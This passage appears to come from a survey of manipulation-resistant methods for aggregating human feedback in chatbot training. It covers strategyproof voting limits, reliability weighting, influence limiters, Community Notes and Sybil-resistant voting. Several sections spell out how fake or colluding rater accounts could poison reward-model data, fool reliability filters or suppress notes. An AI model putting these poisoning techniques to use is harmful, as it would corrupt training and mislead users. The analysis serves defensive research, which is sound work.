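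MaxMin-RLHF is meant to protect such minorities by maximising the satisfaction of the least satisfied rater, but it rewards raters for exaggerating their dissatisfaction. In an example by Kleine Buening and colleagues with two raters and two answers, the first rater's satisfaction is 0.5 with the first answer and 0.75 with the second, while the other rater's is 0.5 and 0.375. The method chooses the first answer. If the first rater pretends to get no satisfaction from it, the method switches to the second, which that rater prefers.

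Making a method fully strategyproof isn't a good solution either. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, states that any deterministic voting rule that is strategyproof and can choose at least three different options must be a dictatorship, meaning it always chooses one particular voter's favourite. Kleine Buening and colleagues turn each possible election into a feedback problem to show that, in reward learning with $k$ raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best achievable welfare.

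To see where $1/k$ comes from, suppose the dictator gets 1 point from response P and 0.99 from Q, while each of the nine other raters gets 0 from P and 1 from Q. The dictator chooses P, for a total of 1 point, although Q would give 9.99.

Drawing the dictator at random doesn't avoid the limit. Suppose ten raters have ten different favourites, each worth 1 point to one person and nothing to the rest, and all share a second choice worth 0.99 to each of them. A random dictator picks one of the favourites, for a total of 1 point, when the second choice would give 9.9. Other random strategyproof rules are mixtures of dictatorships and rules that only choose between two fixed options, and both options might be bad.

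With 1,000 raters, the worst-case guarantee can be no better than 0.1 per cent of the best possible welfare. But if raters mostly want the same thing, the outcome will usually be good even when one randomly chosen rater decides.

### A median that is almost strategyproof

Kleine Buening and colleagues get a better guarantee by adding assumptions. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, finds the feature weights that best fit each rater's comparisons (the maximum likelihood estimates, or MLEs) and takes the median weight for each feature. They assume that the chatbot can turn each feature up or down independently, so the best behaviour depends only on whether each median is positive or negative.

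Suppose five raters' weights on humour are −2, −1, 1, 3 and 4. The median is 1, so the chatbot becomes funnier. The rater at −2 dislikes this, but reporting −1,000 would leave the median at 1, and reporting a positive weight couldn't lower it. If the algorithm knew everyone's reported weights exactly, nobody could gain by lying.

The assumption about features is hard to satisfy because real features conflict. For example, a chatbot can't easily make its answers both much shorter and more detailed.

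The algorithm also has to estimate the weights from comparisons. It considers all the weights that are plausible given each rater's data and chooses the behaviour with the best worst case. With high probability, a rater's gain from lying is at most a constant times

$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of comparisons per rater, $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails, and $\kappa_i$ is larger when rater $i$'s comparisons cover the chatbot's possible behaviours poorly. Leaving out logarithms and coverage, the loss of welfare is at most proportional to

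$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

Adding raters shrinks the first term but increases the second. If the number of raters doubles, each must supply four times as many comparisons to keep the second term unchanged. With 5 features and 100 raters, reducing that term to 0.1 would take 5 million comparisons per rater, compared with an average of 41 in the PRISM experiment. These are upper limits, so the algorithm could do much better in practice, but Kleine Buening and colleagues report no experiments.

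Their theorem doesn't address how much feedback a rater submits. Each rater receives the same number of comparisons, chosen in advance, and decides only how to answer them. Kleine Buening and colleagues say the number could easily differ between raters, but a rater in the model still couldn't choose to submit more or open a second account. In the humour example, two fake accounts that report −1 would make the median negative.

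### Limiting a group to its share

Kim and colleagues don't try to remove every incentive to lie. They ask how much a group can get by lying, where a group is everyone who has the same favourite response. Under their condition, population-bounded manipulability, a group with a share $w$ of the population can't raise its favourite's probability above

$$\gamma_1 w+\gamma_2, \qquad \gamma_1>0,\quad \gamma_1+\gamma_2=1.$$

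In the strictest version, $\gamma_1=1$, so a group with 10 per cent of the population gets its favourite at most 10 per cent of the time.

Standard training fails even the loosest version. If 50.1 per cent of people prefer X to Y, reinforcement learning that only maximises reward produces a chatbot that always gives X, but if that share drops to 49.9 per cent, the chatbot always gives Y. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative that looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats by majority, switches in the same way.

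Random dictatorship satisfies the strictest version. Each time the chatbot answers, it picks a rater at random and gives that rater's favourite response. A group can't gain by lying, because naming a different favourite only makes its real favourite less likely to be chosen. Like the user-centric royalty rule, random dictatorship gives everyone an equal say.

Unfortunately, pooled comparisons don't contain the information that random dictatorship needs. Kim and colleagues prove this with two populations:

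| Population | Rankings | People whose favourite is B |
|---|---|---|
| First | One third each: A, B, C; B, A, C; C, A, B | One third |
| Second | Two thirds A, B, C; one third C, B, A | None |

In both populations, two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer A to C, and two thirds prefer B to C. A developer who knows only these shares can't tell whether the chatbot should give B a third of the time or never.

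The missing information is which comparisons came from the same person. A developer who keeps rater IDs could estimate each rater's favourite if raters judged enough of the same responses. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies random dictatorship as its main example of a strategyproof rule, but it starts from reported preferences and sets aside the problem of estimating them.

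Kim and colleagues designed a rule that works with pooled data. For each response, the rule takes its worst head-to-head result, $u_i$, which is the most people who could have it as their favourite. The chatbot then gives each response with a probability proportional to $u_i$.

In the earlier example, where B's supporters are 45 per cent of raters, the worst results for A, B and C are 55, 45 and 25 per cent. The chatbot therefore gives them 44, 36 and 20 per cent of the time. If B's supporters falsely rank C above A, A's worst result falls to 30 per cent and B's probability rises to 45 per cent, which equals its supporters' share of raters. Under Borda, the same lie raised B's probability from zero to 100 per cent.

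B's supporters won't always be held to their share so neatly. The general limit is

$$\frac{u_k}{u_k+1-w_k}\ \le\ \frac{w_k+1}{2},$$

and the right-hand side is weak for small groups, since it would let 10 per cent of the population take 55 per cent of the answers. The left-hand side is more informative. If a 10 per cent group's favourite has at least 50 per cent support against every rival, lying could raise its probability to about 36 per cent. If some rival beats it by 90 per cent to 10, the limit is 10 per cent. A group promoting a claim that almost nobody else accepts would be close to the second case.

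Kim and colleagues tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, drawing 100,000 comparisons in each of 50 runs. They also tried versions with a parameter $\beta$ that shifts probability towards the responses with the highest $u_i$.

| Method | Win rate against a random film | Proportionality | Average gain from one group's lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 77.8% | 0 | 6.1 percentage points |
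| Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 | 1.2 percentage points |
| Kim and colleagues, $\beta = 0$ | 59.9% | 0.49 | Below both of the above |
| Kim and colleagues, $\beta = 1$ | Between 59.9% and 77.8% | Between 0 and 0.49 | 0.09 percentage points |

Proportionality here is the lowest value, across all groups, of the probability of recommending a group's favourite divided by that group's share. Manipulation falls sharply, but so does the win rate at $\beta = 0$. The average gain of 6.1 points understates what a successful lie achieves under standard training. Standard training always recommends a single film, so the average presumably comes from about one lie in sixteen succeeding completely and the rest achieving nothing.

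Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters. On questions about favourite colours, with 1,000 simulated raters, their rule at $\beta = 0$ won 61.6 per cent of comparisons against the original model and had a proportionality of 0.09. DPO won 85.7 per cent and had a proportionality of zero. The methods differed much less on ordinary instructions with simulated groups of 80 and 20 per cent. When the groups wanted different levels of expertise, for example, their rule's proportionality was 0.14 and DPO's was 0.13. They attribute the small difference to noise from the model that sorted the answers into groups. They measured manipulation only on the films, so we don't know how well the rule would protect chatbots against it.

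### Why a cap on weight doesn't cap the outcome

Suppose 55 per cent of honest raters prefer X to Y, and an influence cap limits an attacker to 10 per cent of the total weight. If the attacker puts all of it on Y, X's share falls to $0.9 \times 55 = 49.5$ per cent. A chatbot that always gives the higher-scoring answer then switches from X to Y, even though the attacker stayed within the cap.

Developers usually soften this by penalising the chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour. If the original model gave X and Y equally often, and a share $p$ of the weighted comparisons favours X, training with a penalty of strength $K$ leads to

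$$\frac{\pi(X)}{\pi(Y)}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/K},$$

where $\pi$ is the probability of each answer.

| Final step | X's probability before the attack | After |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship, or $K = 1$ | 55% | 49.5% |
| $K = 0.1$ | 88% | 45% |
| $K = 0.02$ | Over 99.9% | 27% |
| No penalty | 100% | 0% |

The attacker has a tenth of the weight in every row. With a weak penalty, that moves the outcome by more than 70 percentage points.

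Proportional rules are sometimes less safe than picking the winner. If 95 per cent of honest raters prefer a true answer to a false one, the same attacker reduces the true answer's share to 85.5 per cent, and a chatbot that picks the winner still always gives the true answer. Under random dictatorship, the false answer's probability rises from 5 to 14.5 per cent. Picking a winner therefore suits questions of fact on which most honest raters are right, while a proportional rule limits the damage on divided questions of taste or politics.

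When the final step picks a winner and honest support for X is $p$, an attacker needs more than

$$1-\frac{1}{2p}$$

of the total weight to change the result. That is 47 per cent of the weight if $p$ is 95 per cent, 9 per cent if $p$ is 55 per cent and only 0.2 per cent if $p$ is 50.1 per cent. No practical cap would protect the closest questions. A developer could identify them by their margins and have the chatbot present both views, or ask more screened raters.

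### Who the theorems count as voters

| Result | Voters | What the theorem takes as given |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry ranks by Borda count (Siththaranjan and colleagues) | Raters, sampled equally often | Every pair of options is sampled equally often |
| Training can fail both conditions (Ge and colleagues) | People | Each person submits one complete ranking |
| More flexible models can fail too (Hollender and Kraiczy) | Written principles | Each principle is a fixed direction in the features |
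| The $1/k$ limit and the median's guarantees (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | $k$ raters | Each rater has the same number of comparisons |
| A group's gain is limited by its share (Kim and colleagues) | Groups with the same favourite | Each group's share of the population |

All these results assume a fixed list of voters, and flooding changes that list. In pooled data, the population shares that Kim and colleagues describe are shares of the comparisons. An account that supplies 30 per cent of the comparisons therefore counts as 30 per cent of the population, and the theorem entitles it to 30 per cent of the answers.

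Giving every rater equal weight before calculating the pairwise shares would stop one busy account from doing this, but not a group of fake accounts. Only work on false-name-proof voting drops the assumption that each account belongs to a different person.

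## Weights earned by a rater's record or by agreement across groups

A developer who can't tell whether two accounts belong to the same person can still weight each account by evidence of how well it rates. An account that clicks at random gets almost no weight, whether it submits ten comparisons or ten thousand, and opening a hundred more like it has very little effect. This works as long as attackers can't fake the evidence.

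### Estimating reliability from agreement

One way to judge a rater's reliability is by how often the rater agrees with others. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026; not the Huang and colleagues who simulated vote rigging on Arena) apply this idea to chatbots in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They assume that each comparison $i$ has an unobserved true answer $t$: the first response is better, the second is better, or they tie. Each rater $j$ has a table $C^{(j)}$, whose entry $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ is the probability that the rater answers $k$ when the truth is $t$.

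The method starts from a rough guess, such as the majority's answers, and then repeats two steps. First it uses the current tables to calculate how likely each true answer is, given the raters' actual answers $y_{ij}$:

$$\gamma_{it} \propto \pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}},$$

where $\pi_t$ is how common answer $t$ is overall. Then it uses those probabilities to re-estimate every rater's table. It stops when the numbers settle. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published this approach in 1979.

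Suppose there are two possible answers, equally common, and a rater's accuracy is $q$. Each rater's vote multiplies the odds of their chosen answer by $q/(1-q)$. If three raters with 60 per cent accuracy choose A and two with 80 per cent accuracy choose B, the factors are $1.5^3 \approx 3.4$ for A and $4^2 = 16$ for B. B therefore has about an 83 per cent chance of being right, even though A got more votes. A vote from a rater with 50 per cent accuracy multiplies the odds by 1, so it has no influence.

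Huang and colleagues train on the inferred answers, drop comparisons the method classes as ties, and reduce the weight of comparisons on which reliable raters disagree. The reduction is mild. An even split gets a weight of 0.5, and a unanimous verdict gets about 0.88.

The method was tested on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters. The table gives the win rates of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO against an older GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user questions.

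| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 43.7% |
| Comparison weights only, without reliability estimates | 42.5% |
| Ordinary DPO, minus comparisons with low rater confidence | 45.2% |
| Reliability estimates only, without comparison weights | 45.4% |
| Full method | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from better answers rather than from the weights. Dropping the comparisons that raters had felt least sure about achieved about half of the gain alone. With a Qwen model in place of Llama, the full method scored 77.1 per cent on this benchmark, slightly below ordinary DPO's 78.2.

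The largest gain, 20 points, came with SimPO, a variant of DPO, on a second dataset called HelpSteer2. SimPO had done very badly there on its own. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers treated everyone who gave the first judgement on a comparison as one rater, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on. The gain therefore can't have come from knowledge of individual people's records.

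Most of the raters with the lowest reliability scores on MultiPref had simply labelled very few comparisons. This is a serious limitation for a public chatbot, where most people rate only occasionally and the developer has to give them some default weight. A high default also gives that weight to every new fake account, while a low one leaves most honest people with little influence.

### Checking raters against a better answer

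Agreement can't be measured unless several people judge the same responses, and chatbot users seldom do. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a test that needs only one rater per comparison. The developer generates one response with a strong model and the other with a weaker one, then records how often each user picks the stronger model's response. If attentive people pick it a fraction $\mu$ of the time, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ picks it with probability

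$$\tfrac12 + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac12\right).$$

When $\mu$ is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74 per cent of the time, and a user who clicks at random picks it 50 per cent. Over 50 comparisons, chance typically moves a user's percentage by 6 or 7 points, so 50 comparisons are enough to separate the two extremes fairly well, but not to measure small differences.

Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 comparisons each, using an existing reward model to make the attentive choices. They dropped the fifth of users who seemed least attentive and trained a model on the rest with DPO. At $\mu = 0.74$, filtering raised the model's win rate over the untrained version from 60 to 64 per cent. When both responses in a comparison came from the same model, filtering left the win rate at 59 per cent. Filtering by the users' true attentiveness would have raised it to 67 per cent.

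This simulation tested careless users, not hostile ones. An attacker could choose the better response on 45 ordinary prompts, promote a false claim on the other 5, and look about as attentive as anyone else. The filter also doesn't limit volume. If an account passes with 10,000 comparisons, all 10,000 count, so the developer would still need an influence cap.

### When fake accounts look the most reliable

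Scoring raters by agreement is circular, because the raters being scored also determine the answers they are scored against. Suppose eight fake accounts always choose the wrong answer and five honest raters are right 90 per cent of the time. The majority is always wrong, so the fakes appear to be right every time and the honest raters only 10 per cent of the time. The formula then counts an honest vote for A as evidence for B. More votes cannot correct the mistake, because reversing every true answer and every rater's accuracy fits the votes equally well.

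Fake accounts can take control without being a majority. Suppose ten honest raters are each right 60 per cent of the time, and four fake accounts all submit the same random answers. Because the four vote as a block, they are on the winning side about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 58.5 per cent for an honest rater. In the next step, the four fakes together multiply the odds of their answer by about 900, while all ten honest raters, if they agreed, would multiply the odds of theirs by only 31. The fakes now decide every comparison, so the following step estimates their accuracy at 100 per cent and the honest raters' at about 50 per cent.

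A simple vote among the ten honest raters would be right 73 per cent of the time. Adding the four fakes lowers this to 62 per cent, and reliability weighting lowers it further, to 50. The formula assumes that raters make mistakes independently, so it treats copied answers as strong evidence of accuracy. A developer could look for accounts that agree with each other more often than their accuracy explains, but attackers could add some random disagreement to avoid detection.

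Outside evidence removes the circularity, which is why the method of Driss and colleagues, described earlier, started from a small set of trusted comparisons. An attacker can still behave well on anything that resembles a test, so it matters how much harm an account can do after it has earned a good record.

### The influence limiter

Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008) gives a limit on that harm. It summarises the influence limiter, an algorithm they introduced in 2007. The algorithm applies to a system that predicts how much a target user will like an item and revises the prediction as other people's ratings arrive. Once the target has rated the item, the system can calculate whether each rater's revision improved or worsened the prediction.

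The developer chooses the number of fake accounts to withstand, $n$, and the total damage to tolerate, $c$. Every rater starts with an allowance of $c/n$, which grows when their ratings improve predictions and shrinks when they make predictions worse. The algorithm reduces each new rating's effect so that it can do no more harm than the rater's current allowance. Each account can therefore do at most $c/n$ more harm than good, and $n$ accounts together can do at most $c$ more.

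If one account has already moved a prediction to the right place, a second account that repeats its rating earns no credit, because it doesn't change the prediction. The four fake accounts in the last example would gain no credit for agreeing with each other.

The price is that the system also ignores much of what new honest raters contribute. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost per honest rater is at most proportional to

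$$\log\frac{n}{c}.$$

A logarithm appears because a rater's allowance grows like compound interest: a larger allowance permits more influence, so the next good rating adds more to it. Suppose $c = 1$ and each good rating increases the allowance by 10 per cent. With $n = 1{,}000$, a rater needs about 72 good ratings to get from 0.001 to 1. With $n$ at a million, a rater needs about 145, so protecting against a thousand times as many accounts only doubles the wait. But the average rater in the PRISM experiment supplied 41 comparisons, and 41 good ratings would raise the allowance to only 0.05 even with $n = 1{,}000$, so most honest raters would leave before they had much influence.

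Resnick and Sami also prove that any system with the same protection must, in the worst case, lose information in proportion to $\log(n/c)$, so a cleverer algorithm can't avoid this loss. Their proof uses attackers who guess at random, some of whom will look well informed by luck. If 1,024 accounts guess the answers to ten two-way questions, one of them on average gets all ten right. No useful system can therefore withstand an unlimited number of accounts, because it would have to discard everything that honest raters submit.

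The bound on damage also has limits. It covers only net harm, so an account could slightly improve a thousand predictions about recipes and use all the credit on one dangerous medical answer. It counts only a rating's immediate effect, not how that rating might mislead later predictions. It also depends on the target's own verdict. In training a reward model, a panel of screened raters could supply that verdict by judging a random sample of comparisons afterwards, but a false claim outside the sample wouldn't reduce the attacker's credit. Resnick and Sami designed the algorithm for recommendations, and its guarantee doesn't automatically extend to a neural network in which one comparison changes the scores of many responses.

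### Community Notes

Community Notes, the crowdsourced fact-checking system on X, rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. Contributors write notes that add context to misleading posts and rate each other's notes. According to Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, the pilot version displayed whichever note had the most helpful ratings. Contributors tended to rate notes from their own political side as helpful, so X switched to what it calls a bridging algorithm.

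Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, explain its basic formula. A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The algorithm predicts rater $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, $i_u$ is how generous this rater is, and $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the rater's and the note's positions on a single spectrum of opinion. The product $f_u f_n$ is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for partisanship. The algorithm fits all these numbers to the ratings at once, a technique called matrix factorization. Under the basic rule, it publishes a note if $i_n$ is above 0.4 and $f_n$ is between −0.5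 and 0.5.

Suppose raters on the left have $f_u = -1$, those on the right have $f_u = 1$, and $\mu + i_u$ is 0.2 for everyone. If we leave out the penalties that keep fitted numbers small, two notes with 100 raters each might come out as follows.

| | Partisan note | Bridging note |
|---|---|---|
| Right-wing raters who call it helpful | 90 out of 90 | 35 out of 50 |
| Left-wing raters who call it helpful | 0 out of 10 | 35 out of 50 |
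| Overall | 90% | 70% |
| $i_n$ | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| $f_n$ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Published | No | Yes |

If another 9,000 right-wing raters call the partisan note helpful, its $i_n$ is still 0.3, whether they are real people or fake accounts. To raise it, an attacker needs support from both sides. Because the algorithm infers raters' positions from their past ratings, some of the fake accounts would first have to build a history of rating like the other side.

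X also makes contributor accounts harder to obtain. A contributor must have used X for at least six months, have a verified phone number and have no recent rule violations. New contributors can only rate notes at first. They earn the right to write them when enough of their ratings match the notes' final status, which is another reward for agreeing with the outcome.

*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025), since updated with data to June 2026, found that the top 1 per cent of authors have written 36 per cent of all helpful notes, the ones the public sees, since 2024, and the top 7.5 per cent have written half. Raters decide whether a note is published, and they far outnumber authors. About 605,000 people write or rate in a typical month, and only about 40,000 of them write. The most active authors therefore have great influence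 over which posts get a note and how it is worded, but not over whether it is published.

### How easily raters can block a note

Stopping a note is much easier than getting one published. Truong and colleagues ran X's open-source code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. Even when every rater was honest, the algorithm failed to publish at least 40 per cent of the helpful notes. In a smaller test where every rater rated every note, it missed only 1.3 per cent, so a shortage of ratings probably causes much of the problem.

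They then made some raters mark down any note that seemed good enough to publish. These raters didn't coordinate, but once they made up about 12 per cent of all raters, the system published only unhelpful notes.

Community Notes has the same circularity problem, because it filters out raters who often disagree with its final decisions. The filter caught most of the bad raters while they made up less than about 10 per cent of all raters. Above 12 per cent, they changed the decisions, so they no longer appeared to disagree with them. An honest rater who called a blocked note helpful would then be the one disagreeing.

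Truong and colleagues report that between 5 and 20 per cent of raters, acting together, could suppress the helpful notes they targeted. All these results come from simulations, with one run for each combination of settings in the 12 per cent experiment, and real saboteurs might be easier or harder to catch. Still, the simulated raters followed the assumptions about how people rate that the algorithm is built on, which should have favoured it.

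Ordinary partisanship can block notes even when nobody coordinates to block them. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a finding that X never showed users 74 per cent of the accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite 2026 research by Andreou and Sirivianos suggesting that the system also works poorly on topics that divide people along more than one line, which a single spectrum can't represent.

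None of these studies applied bridging to a reward model. A developer could do so by estimating how much better one response is than another after adjusting for which side each rater is on. But as with Tournesol's 20th percentile, making a false answer hard to promote would help much less if attackers could still keep the true one's score low.

### Raters who honestly disagree

Any scheme that rewards agreement can penalise raters for holding unusual opinions. If 70 raters always prefer short answers and 30 always prefer long ones, a method that assumes one true answer rates the 70 as perfectly accurate and the 30 as always wrong. Pooled training with an equal number of comparisons from each rater would at least predict that a rater prefers the long answer 30 per cent of the time.

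Huang and colleagues say their inferred answer is a statistical summary and isn't meant to force one correct view on everybody, but their method still reduces the influence of the minority's votes. It classed 29 per cent of the MultiPref comparisons as ties and dropped them, compared with 12 per cent under a simple vote, and some of the dropped comparisons must have reflected real differences in taste.

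*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts and found that their disagreement about harm was partly systematic. Raters who had experienced more online toxicity gave higher harm scores, while more educated, male or liberal raters gave lower ones. These traits and a few psychological measures explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in scores, or 7 per cent when interactions between them were included. But a filter that removed raters for giving unusually high harm scores would remove some of those with the most experience of online toxicity.

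Testing raters against a better answer can also be unfair. Cai and Li assume in their main analysis that the stronger model wins equally often for every user. Suppose it wins 98 per cent of the time overall but only 60 per cent in a language it handles poorly. A perfectly attentive speaker of that language would appear to have an attentiveness of about 0.2. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking the prompts into account, which would help if the developer knew which groups mattered.

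In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose measuring how consistent raters are with themselves. They argue that checking raters against experts works poorly when people can legitimately prefer different responses. Someone who always prefers long answers passes a self-consistency test, however few people share that taste. A script that always promotes the same product also passes, so the test is better at protecting minority preferences than at stopping flooding.

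Assessing raters by repeating items also takes a lot of data. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating at least 5 per cent of each rater's items and collecting 15 to 20 repeats before assessing a rater. At 5 per cent, a rater would have to judge 300 items to produce 15 repeats, and PRISM's average rater would produce two.

### The verdicts that filtering changed

Selecting consistent raters can change the result even when nobody is cheating. In the PluriHarms test mentioned earlier, filtering flipped 18.6 per cent of majority verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters from the full pool, the more consistent half or the less consistent half, and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the five scored it above 50 out of 100.

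That figure probably overstates the effect of the filter. In their appendix, verdicts changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3 per cent) when they used only the consistent half of the raters, and on 11 when they used only the inconsistent half. The two counts together make 18.7 per cent, so the headline figure seems to combine them. Some verdicts close to the threshold would also change if a developer dropped half the raters at random, and the appendix doesn't give a figure for that.

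Even 11 per cent is a lot for a safety dataset. Keeping only the consistent raters, who were harsher, would also produce a stricter model. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the lenient raters were careless or simply more tolerant.

The consistency measure can't settle this. Ghafouri and colleagues compared how much a rater's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. They didn't show people the same prompt twice for this measure. A rater who gives a mild question about self-harm 10 points and a detailed request for methods 90 will look inconsistent, although the distinction is sensible. PluriHarms deliberately includes prompts of varying severity, so some of the "inconsistent" raters may have been paying closer attention than the others.

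In the same study, age, race, education, politics and other traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so the filter wouldn't have removed any group defined by these traits wholesale. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

### Keeping a separate record for each group

A developer can avoid judging every rater by the majority's taste by keeping a separate record of each rater for each group of users. In the influence limiter, the target can be a group of users who all receive the same recommendations, so a rater whose opinions don't help predict what most people like can still earn influence over what a smaller group sees.

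Christiano (2014), in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, proves a guarantee that covers every honest group at once, even though the system isn't told in advance who belongs to which group. In one version, people decide whether to try things such as films or restaurants. Each honest group does nearly as well as if it had known from the start which ones suited its members on average, even if most other users are dishonest and working together.

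Small groups wait longest for the benefit. If honest members are a fraction $\alpha$ of all users, the average loss per member over $k$ interactions per user is at most proportional to

$$\frac{k^{2/3}}{\alpha}.$$

Ignoring constant factors, this is smaller than $k$, the most a member could gain, only when $k$ exceeds $1/\alpha^3$. A group with 10 per cent of users would therefore need more than 1,000 interactions per member, and a group with 1 per cent would need more than a million. The protocol also needs to make different decisions for different people. A single reward model gives everyone the same scores, so a developer would have to train several or personalise one.

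The bound also gets worse as fake accounts join. Each one can increase the honest users' total loss by up to an amount proportional to $k^{2/3}$, so an attacker who can open accounts for free can still make a small group's guarantee worthless.

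## Fake accounts and the cost of an identity

A developer who gives every rater equal weight, or caps each rater's influence, is relying on each account belonging to a different person. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which gave the problem of fake accounts its usual name, shows how hard this is to ensure.

Douceur considered computers whose only contact is through messages over a network. The only direct way for two accounts to prove they have different owners is to do something together that one owner couldn't do alone, such as each solving a hard puzzle within the same minute. An attacker with $\rho$ times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as $\rho$ people. If the puzzle is easy enough for an old phone, someone with a machine 1,000 times as fast can open 1,000 accounts.

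Even that limit holds only if everyone takes the test at the same time. If people can sign up whenever they like, as they can with a public chatbot, an attacker can solve one puzzle after another and open as many accounts as they want.

Existing members could vouch for new ones instead. But if a newcomer needs $q$ vouchers, any $q$ members who work together can admit an unlimited number of fake accounts. A developer could limit each account to vouching for $v$ others. When $v$ is smaller than $q$, a group of $F$ accounts can grow to at most $F/(1-v/q)$. With $q=3$ and $v=2$, three conspirators can never have more than nine accounts. The same rule would also stop an honest community of 1,000 from growing beyond 3,000, and raising $v$ to 3 would remove the limit for everyone.

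Douceur concludes that a large open system needs some authority to certify identities. Sites often rely on one without saying so. A site that checks phone numbers, for instance, relies on phone companies to keep numbers scarce. Douceur warns that changes to such a mechanism can quietly undermine the system that depends on it. Other researchers haven't found an easy alternative. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reviewed 90 papers, and about half either recommended certification or offered no solution.

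### Voting rules that ignore extra accounts

A voting rule might instead make extra accounts useless. *False-Name-Proof Locations of Two Facilities* (Sonoda et al., 2016) gives an example close to chatbot feedback. A company surveys an online forum about a new product, and a customer answers several times from different email accounts. A rule is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by doing this, and majority voting does not meet that condition.

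False-name-proofness is very restrictive when combined with participation, the condition that nobody does better by not voting. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025) show why in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*. Suppose a rater prefers response X to response Y, and a second account casts the same vote. The extra vote can't help X, or the rater would have a reason to open the account. It can't hurt X either, or an honest person with the same preference would do better not to vote. So the extra vote changes nothing, and the rule must ignore how many accounts cast the same vote. A hundred votes for X and one for Y must give the same result as one vote each, which is a coin toss if the rule treats X and Y alike.

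*Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) identifies every rule that meets both conditions and treats all options alike. With some fixed probability, each such rule ignores the votes and picks an option at random. Otherwise, it draws two options at random. If every voter prefers the same one, that option wins. If not, a coin toss decides between the two.

Suppose the rule never ignores the votes, and 1,000 raters all rank three responses X, Y, Z. X then wins two thirds of the time and Y one third. If one fake account submits the ranking Z, Y, X, each response wins a third of the time. A second fake account would add nothing, because the first has already cancelled out the other 1,000 rankings. The rule removes the incentive to open extra accounts, but it doesn't protect against a single hostile rater.

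Conitzer's theorem covers voters who can submit different rankings from different accounts. Bonifacio and Fioravanti show that even when people can only repeat their own ranking, no deterministic rule satisfies both conditions and treats all options alike.

### What changes when an account has a price

Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, found a much better rule by assuming that extra votes cost something. Each voter's first vote is free and each further one costs $c$, measured as a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. If A has $x_A$ votes, B has fewer but at least one, and the lead is $x_A-x_B$, then A wins with probability

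$$\min\left(1,\ \tfrac12+c\,(x_A-x_B)\right).$$

An extra vote costs $c$ and raises a side's chance of winning by at most $c$, so nobody gains by casting it. At $c=0.15$, a lead of one vote gives A a 65 per cent chance, and a lead of four makes A certain to win. Wagman and Conitzer prove that no other false-name-proof rule that treats both options alike and satisfies participation follows the majority more closely.

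The probability that the rule chooses the majority's favourite approaches 1 as the electorate grows. The rule leaves the result to chance only when the lead is below $1/(2c)$ votes, and this threshold stays fixed while the typical lead in a random electorate grows with its size. *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives* (2014), by the same researchers, extends the analysis to costs that change with each extra account.

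This result breaks down when people share the costs. Suppose two people support A, two support B, and $c=0.15$. If A's supporters each buy one extra vote, A's chance rises from 50 to 80 per cent. Each of them gains 0.30 and pays 0.15. To deter groups of any size, the rule has to respond far less, and A's chance becomes roughly

$$\tfrac12+c\,\ln\frac{x_A}{x_B}.$$

With 700 votes to 300, that is only 63 per cent, and the figure would be about the same with 700,000 votes to 300,000. A political campaign with many donors is one such group.

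Charging for accounts also doesn't stop people from opening fake ones if each account brings a share of something valuable. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, study a reward divided equally among accounts. If the reward is 10, each account costs 0.1, and three other people have one account each, a fourth person earns 2.40 after costs with one account and 3.80 with two. That person earns the most, about 6.84, with 14 accounts.

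The others can do the same. In equilibrium each person opens 18 or 19 accounts, and together they spend about 7.50 to share a reward of 10. Halving the price of an account doubles the number opened, but total spending stays the same.

Per-rater normalization divides influence in the same way that this reward is divided. If four companies competed to make a chatbot favour their products, the price of an account would determine how many fakes the developer faced, but would barely change how much the companies spent. A higher price would still help, because honest raters don't create extra accounts, and a smaller number of fakes would outweigh fewer honest raters.

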